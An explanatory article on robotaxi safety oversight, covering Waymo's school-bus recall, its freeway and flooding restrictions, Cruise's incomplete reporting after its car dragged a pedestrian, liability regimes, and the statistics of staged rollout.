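In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires government authorisation for a vehicle to count as self-driving, and makes a named company answerable for how it drives. The standard is that of the careful and competent driver described earlier. The safety principles that will explain this standard are still in draft.

The US has no equivalent federal approval for self-driving software. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which Koopman and Widen describe as tests of specific features, mostly of conventional cars. Some states, including California, require permits to run driverless cars. Otherwise, the company itself judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. NHTSA can investigate and require a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, but it usually finds one only after a series of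 crashes or other incidents.

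## What happens when the remaining risk turns into a crash or a fault?

A developer approves a release based on predictions about how the cars will behave. It then has to keep checking those predictions against what happens on public roads for as long as the cars run.

The safety case for a hidden pedestrian, for example, allowed the car to fail to slow on one pass in 1,000. If it actually fails on three, the expected number of serious injuries doubles from one to two per 100 million passes, the most the developer accepted. At that rate, a fleet that passes a million vans a week would seriously injure someone about once a year on average. But its logs would show about 3,000 failures to slow in the first week instead of 1,000, so engineers could probably act before anyone got hurt.

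Engineers call a measurement like this a safety performance indicator. Near misses, hard braking and traffic violations can also be indicators. When an indicator passes its limit, engineers look for the cause. In the meantime, the company can restrict the cars, for instance to certain roads, or take the whole fleet out of service. Once engineers have corrected and tested the software, someone has to approve the cars again. Monitoring then continues, partly to check whether the correction worked.

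In the US, NHTSA can require a recall, which for a robotaxi usually means a software update that the company sends to its own cars. The NTSB can only make recommendations, and some states can restrict or suspend a company's permit.

In May 2024 NHTSA began investigating Waymo after 22 reports of collisions and other unexpected behaviour, and it closed the case after software updates, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. The school bus case has been much harder to close.

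### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and the stop sign on its side is swung out. Buses make these stops every school day, but Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called one of the company's violations of this rule an "edge case".

Waymo describes the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had features to keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A new release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. In some cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus, the software then calculated that the car was in the bus's way, and the car drove on to make room.

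| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the software release with the fault |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
| 22 September | First known event, which Waymo's monitoring detects |
| October | Engineers identify the cause |
| 30 October | An internal safety committee approves an urgent fix |
| 5 to 17 November | The affected cars receive the fix |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
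| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report, covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, but those miles could not reveal a fault that came with the August release. Koopman argued in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the fault was old, Waymo should have found it earlier, and if it was new, the earlier miles had not predicted how safe the cars would be around school buses. Waymo's report supports the view that the fault was new. However, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that Atlanta's school district counted six violations starting in May, before that release, so at least one probably had another cause.

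Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known event, but a media report prompted the federal investigation. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites the report, which described an incident in Atlanta, also on 22 September. A Waymo with nobody at the wheel stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off, and down its other side. NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

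In Austin, Texas, cameras on school buses recorded passing vehicles. In a letter of 20 November, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the school district's lawyers told Waymo that its cars had illegally passed buses 19 times since the school year began, or about 1.5 times a week. In one case a student was still in the road. Five of the violations came after Waymo had assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. Waymo didn't finish installing the fix until 17 November, so its assurance was premature, but the five violations don't prove that the fix failed.

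The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during school-bus hours until it could "guarantee its vehicles will comply with the law". Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had stopped or planned to. Waymo had not stopped, and the district's police chief said in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025) that the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and "respectfully declined to stop operating".

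Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman's rough calculation put Waymo at perhaps ten times worse than human drivers. Neither published enough information for others to check the comparison.

### Did the fix work?

Waymo's cars still sometimes passed stopped school buses after the fix. By the middle of January 2026, the Austin total had reached 24, according to Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That was five more violations in roughly five school weeks, allowing for holidays, compared with the seven or eight expected at the old rate. Even at that rate, five or fewer would happen by chance about a quarter of the time, so the count doesn't show whether the fix had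 reduced the rate at all.

The district couldn't get a strict guarantee, but it could have asked for evidence. By the rule of three, two school weeks without a violation would give 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below 1.5 a week. It would take 20 such weeks to have the same confidence that the rate was below 0.15. The calculation assumes that the cars keep meeting as many buses as before and that cameras record every violation. Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depended on someone happening to see the violation.

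The NTSB began looking into another violation in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. On 9 November NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether a recall had fixed the defect. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times.

That doesn't mean the fix made things worse. The faulty release was in broad use for only about two months before the fix, and almost a year passed between the fix and the query, so more incidents could have happened afterwards even at a lower rate. NHTSA is still trying to establish what caused the incidents. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, which is encouraging, but part of that period was the summer holiday, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation.

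### When the human backup is wrong

In at least one case after the fix, the car stopped correctly, but a remote assistant then gave it false information. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin was picking up students with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended.

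Five other vehicles passed the same bus, three of them before the Waymo requested help, and nobody was hurt. Human drivers break this rule too, but the Waymo had correctly stopped, and it passed the bus only after its request for help got a wrong answer.

A remote assistant makes a car safer only if the assistant makes fewer dangerous mistakes than the car would make alone in the cases it refers. Suppose cars refer 500 encounters with school buses, and assistants wrongly clear the cars to proceed in 1 per cent of them, causing five violations. If the cars waited whenever they were unsure, there would be none, although some would hold up traffic behind a bus whose signals were off. Waymo could also require a second assistant to agree before a car moves. That would slow cars down too, and delays in confirmation had already stranded cars during the San Francisco power cut.

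Remote assistants can be very useful after a crash. When a Waymo hit the girl in Santa Monica, a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. But assistants also make mistakes, so a developer that relies on them as a last resort has to estimate how often this happens and account for it in the safety case. A Senate investigation has also raised concerns about how companies use these workers, School Bus Fleet reported.

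### Who decides when to stop?

Koopman asks what evidence should make a company suspend its service. He thinks a human driver who had passed school buses illegally dozens of times would probably have lost their licence, and he suggests a points system that would force a fleet to stop driving or avoid the situation it handles badly. The district's demand would have stopped Waymo from driving for just over eight hours a day, including both rush hours. Koopman mentions less drastic measures, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking software to keep away from stopped buses, but as far as he knew, Waymo did neither.

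A reader replied to Koopman that cars may still save many lives if they are much safer overall but worse in a few rare situations. But a company can keep its cars away from one such situation and still run them elsewhere, as in the earlier example of the fire engines.

Waymo restricted freeway driving twice in 2026 after its cars drove into roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered freeway construction zones. Waymo limited freeway driving, made changes and lifted the limits. On 18 May, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day, updated the software in June and began to resume service on 25 June.

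The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymos entered a construction zone on US 101. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Waymo must show the department evidence that its corrections work before the cars can return, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In June, Waymo had decided for itself that the cars were ready. Waymo says the incidents on US 101 involved no collisions or injuries, and it has temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

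A restriction can fail as well. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in. The same day, Waymo barred its cars from driving at times and places where faster roads had a high risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), while it worked on a permanent remedy. Yet in May it had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. Restricting where and when the cars drive protects people only to the extent that the company can predict where and when the excluded conditions will occur.

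### Cruise and the missing facts

All of this depends on honest information, and the company that runs the cars usually has most of it. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped.

The software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began to pull over, as it would after a minor crash. The woman was under the car, which dragged her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph, and she was seriously injured. Pulling over is normally prudent, but here the car should have stayed where it was. Cruise could plausibly blame the other driver for the first impact, but not for the dragging.

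Cruise's staff knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day but didn't mention it, and the company's first written report to NHTSA left it out. California's DMV said Cruise had shown it video only up to the car's first stop. Cruise said it had played the whole recording, and lawyers it later hired found that a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing all of it. Even by that account, the staff left regulators to notice the dragging for themselves.

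The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise soon stopped driverless service across the country. In November it recalled 950 cars to correct how they respond after a collision, and its chief executive resigned. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA. It then paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

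Cruise had a software fix within weeks, but it never regained its position. In Austin, the school district had its own recordings, so the dispute didn't depend entirely on what Waymo chose to disclose.

### Who pays when nobody was careless?

Suppose a robotaxi is passing parked vans at 12 mph when a child runs out one metre ahead. The car brakes at once but still hits her and breaks her leg, and everyone agrees that a careful driver would have done no better. Whether she gets compensation depends largely on where she lives.

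| System | What her family must show | Likely result if the car drove carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Somebody failed to take reasonable care | No payment |
| Product liability | A defect in the car or its software caused the injury | No payment, unless a better design was reasonable |
| British insurer-pays law | The car caused the accident while driving itself | The insurer pays, if a court finds that the car caused it |
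| German keeper liability | The injury arose from the vehicle's operation | The keeper's insurer pays, up to a limit |
| New Zealand's public scheme | She was injured in an accident | The scheme covers her treatment |

Under negligence law, a company may still be liable when its car drove carefully, because its staff may have been careless in testing or monitoring. Records showing that the company knew of a fault and kept the cars running can become evidence against it. This might tempt a company to look less closely, so regulators have good reason to require monitoring.

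Product liability concerns the product instead of the conduct. American courts have judged designs by what ordinary consumers expect, or by whether the benefits of a different design would outweigh its cost. Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor, in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System* (2012), argued that the second test leaves manufacturers exposed. The most damaging crashes will be ones they didn't anticipate, and after a crash, people can often easily name a cheap change that would have prevented it. The child's family might say that a £300 corner sensor would have detected her sooner. If they are right, the car may have been defective even if it responded perfectly to what it detected.

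An EU directive on product liability applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and manufacturers can be liable for defects introduced by their own updates. In technically complex cases, courts may presume a defect if proving one would be excessively difficult. Manufacturers can generally still avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, so some unforeseeable harm would go uncompensated.

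Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 avoids much of the argument over fault. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The payment may be lower if the injured person was partly to blame. The Act covers accidents that the vehicle only partly caused, but it doesn't define "cause". A court would still have to decide whether a car that was driving carefully caused the injury to a child who ran in front of it. A broad reading makes sense for compensation, because the insurer can pay without anyone having to show that the car drove badly.

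The best-known recent verdict concerns driver assistance. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured her boyfriend. The driver had been using Tesla's Autopilot and was reaching for a phone he had dropped. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict shows that a manufacturer can be held liable even when a driver was obviously careless, though it doesn't show how a jury would treat a driverless car that drove carefully.

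A lawsuit against Waymo raises a similar question about shared responsibility. Baron reports that a cyclist severely hurt in San Francisco sued in June 2025, claiming that a Waymo had stopped in a no-stopping zone beside a bike lane and that a passenger had opened a door into her path.

Someone must also be responsible for traffic fines. Since July 2026, California police have been able to give the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. These notices create an official record of careless driving even when nobody is hurt.

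### People who never agreed to the risk

Compensating people after an injury doesn't answer the more basic objection that a company learning from its cars' mistakes learns partly from harm to people who never agreed to take part. Passengers at least chose to get in, but the children in Austin had no such choice. When their school district asked for a pause on their behalf, the company refused. In California, state senator Dave Cortese has complained that local officials can't regulate robotaxis on their own streets.

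Developers try to limit this harm through staged deployment, starting with few cars or easy conditions and expanding as evidence accumulates. Suppose a new release has a defect that causes a near miss every 100,000 miles and a crash every two million. Suppose also that engineers need ten near misses to recognise the pattern, then four weeks to correct it.

| | Whole fleet | 5 per cent of the fleet |
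|---|---|---|
| Miles per week | 4 million | 200,000 |
| Miles before engineers recognise the defect | 1 million | 1 million |
| Miles during the four-week correction | 16 million | 800,000 |
| Expected crashes | 8.5 | 0.9 |

A small first stage reduces how far the cars drive while engineers are fixing the defect, but not the number of miles needed to find it. A company that grounds its cars as soon as it recognises the defect gets most of the same benefit, and needs only the first million miles in either case.

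A staged rollout catches a fault only if the early stages include the dangerous situation and somebody is looking for it. Waymo took until mid-September 2025 to deploy its August release broadly, but the first event it traced to the new fault happened on 22 September. The company was also slow to take its cars onto freeways. It had been aiming to do so since 2009 and opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. At the time, its engineering director Pierre Kreitmann pointed out that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. A year later, those situations led California to bar the cars.

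Some of this learning needn't involve strangers. In December 2025, Waymo tested its software using Austin's school buses, with the district's cooperation. It could have run such tests before the school year began, with no children nearby.

Learner drivers also put strangers at risk without asking them. People accept this partly because an instructor sits beside the learner and an outside examiner decides when they may drive alone. Staged deployment can protect the public in a similar way if somebody outside the company can halt the next stage. Texas schoolchildren didn't have that protection in November 2025, when Waymo itself decided to keep driving.
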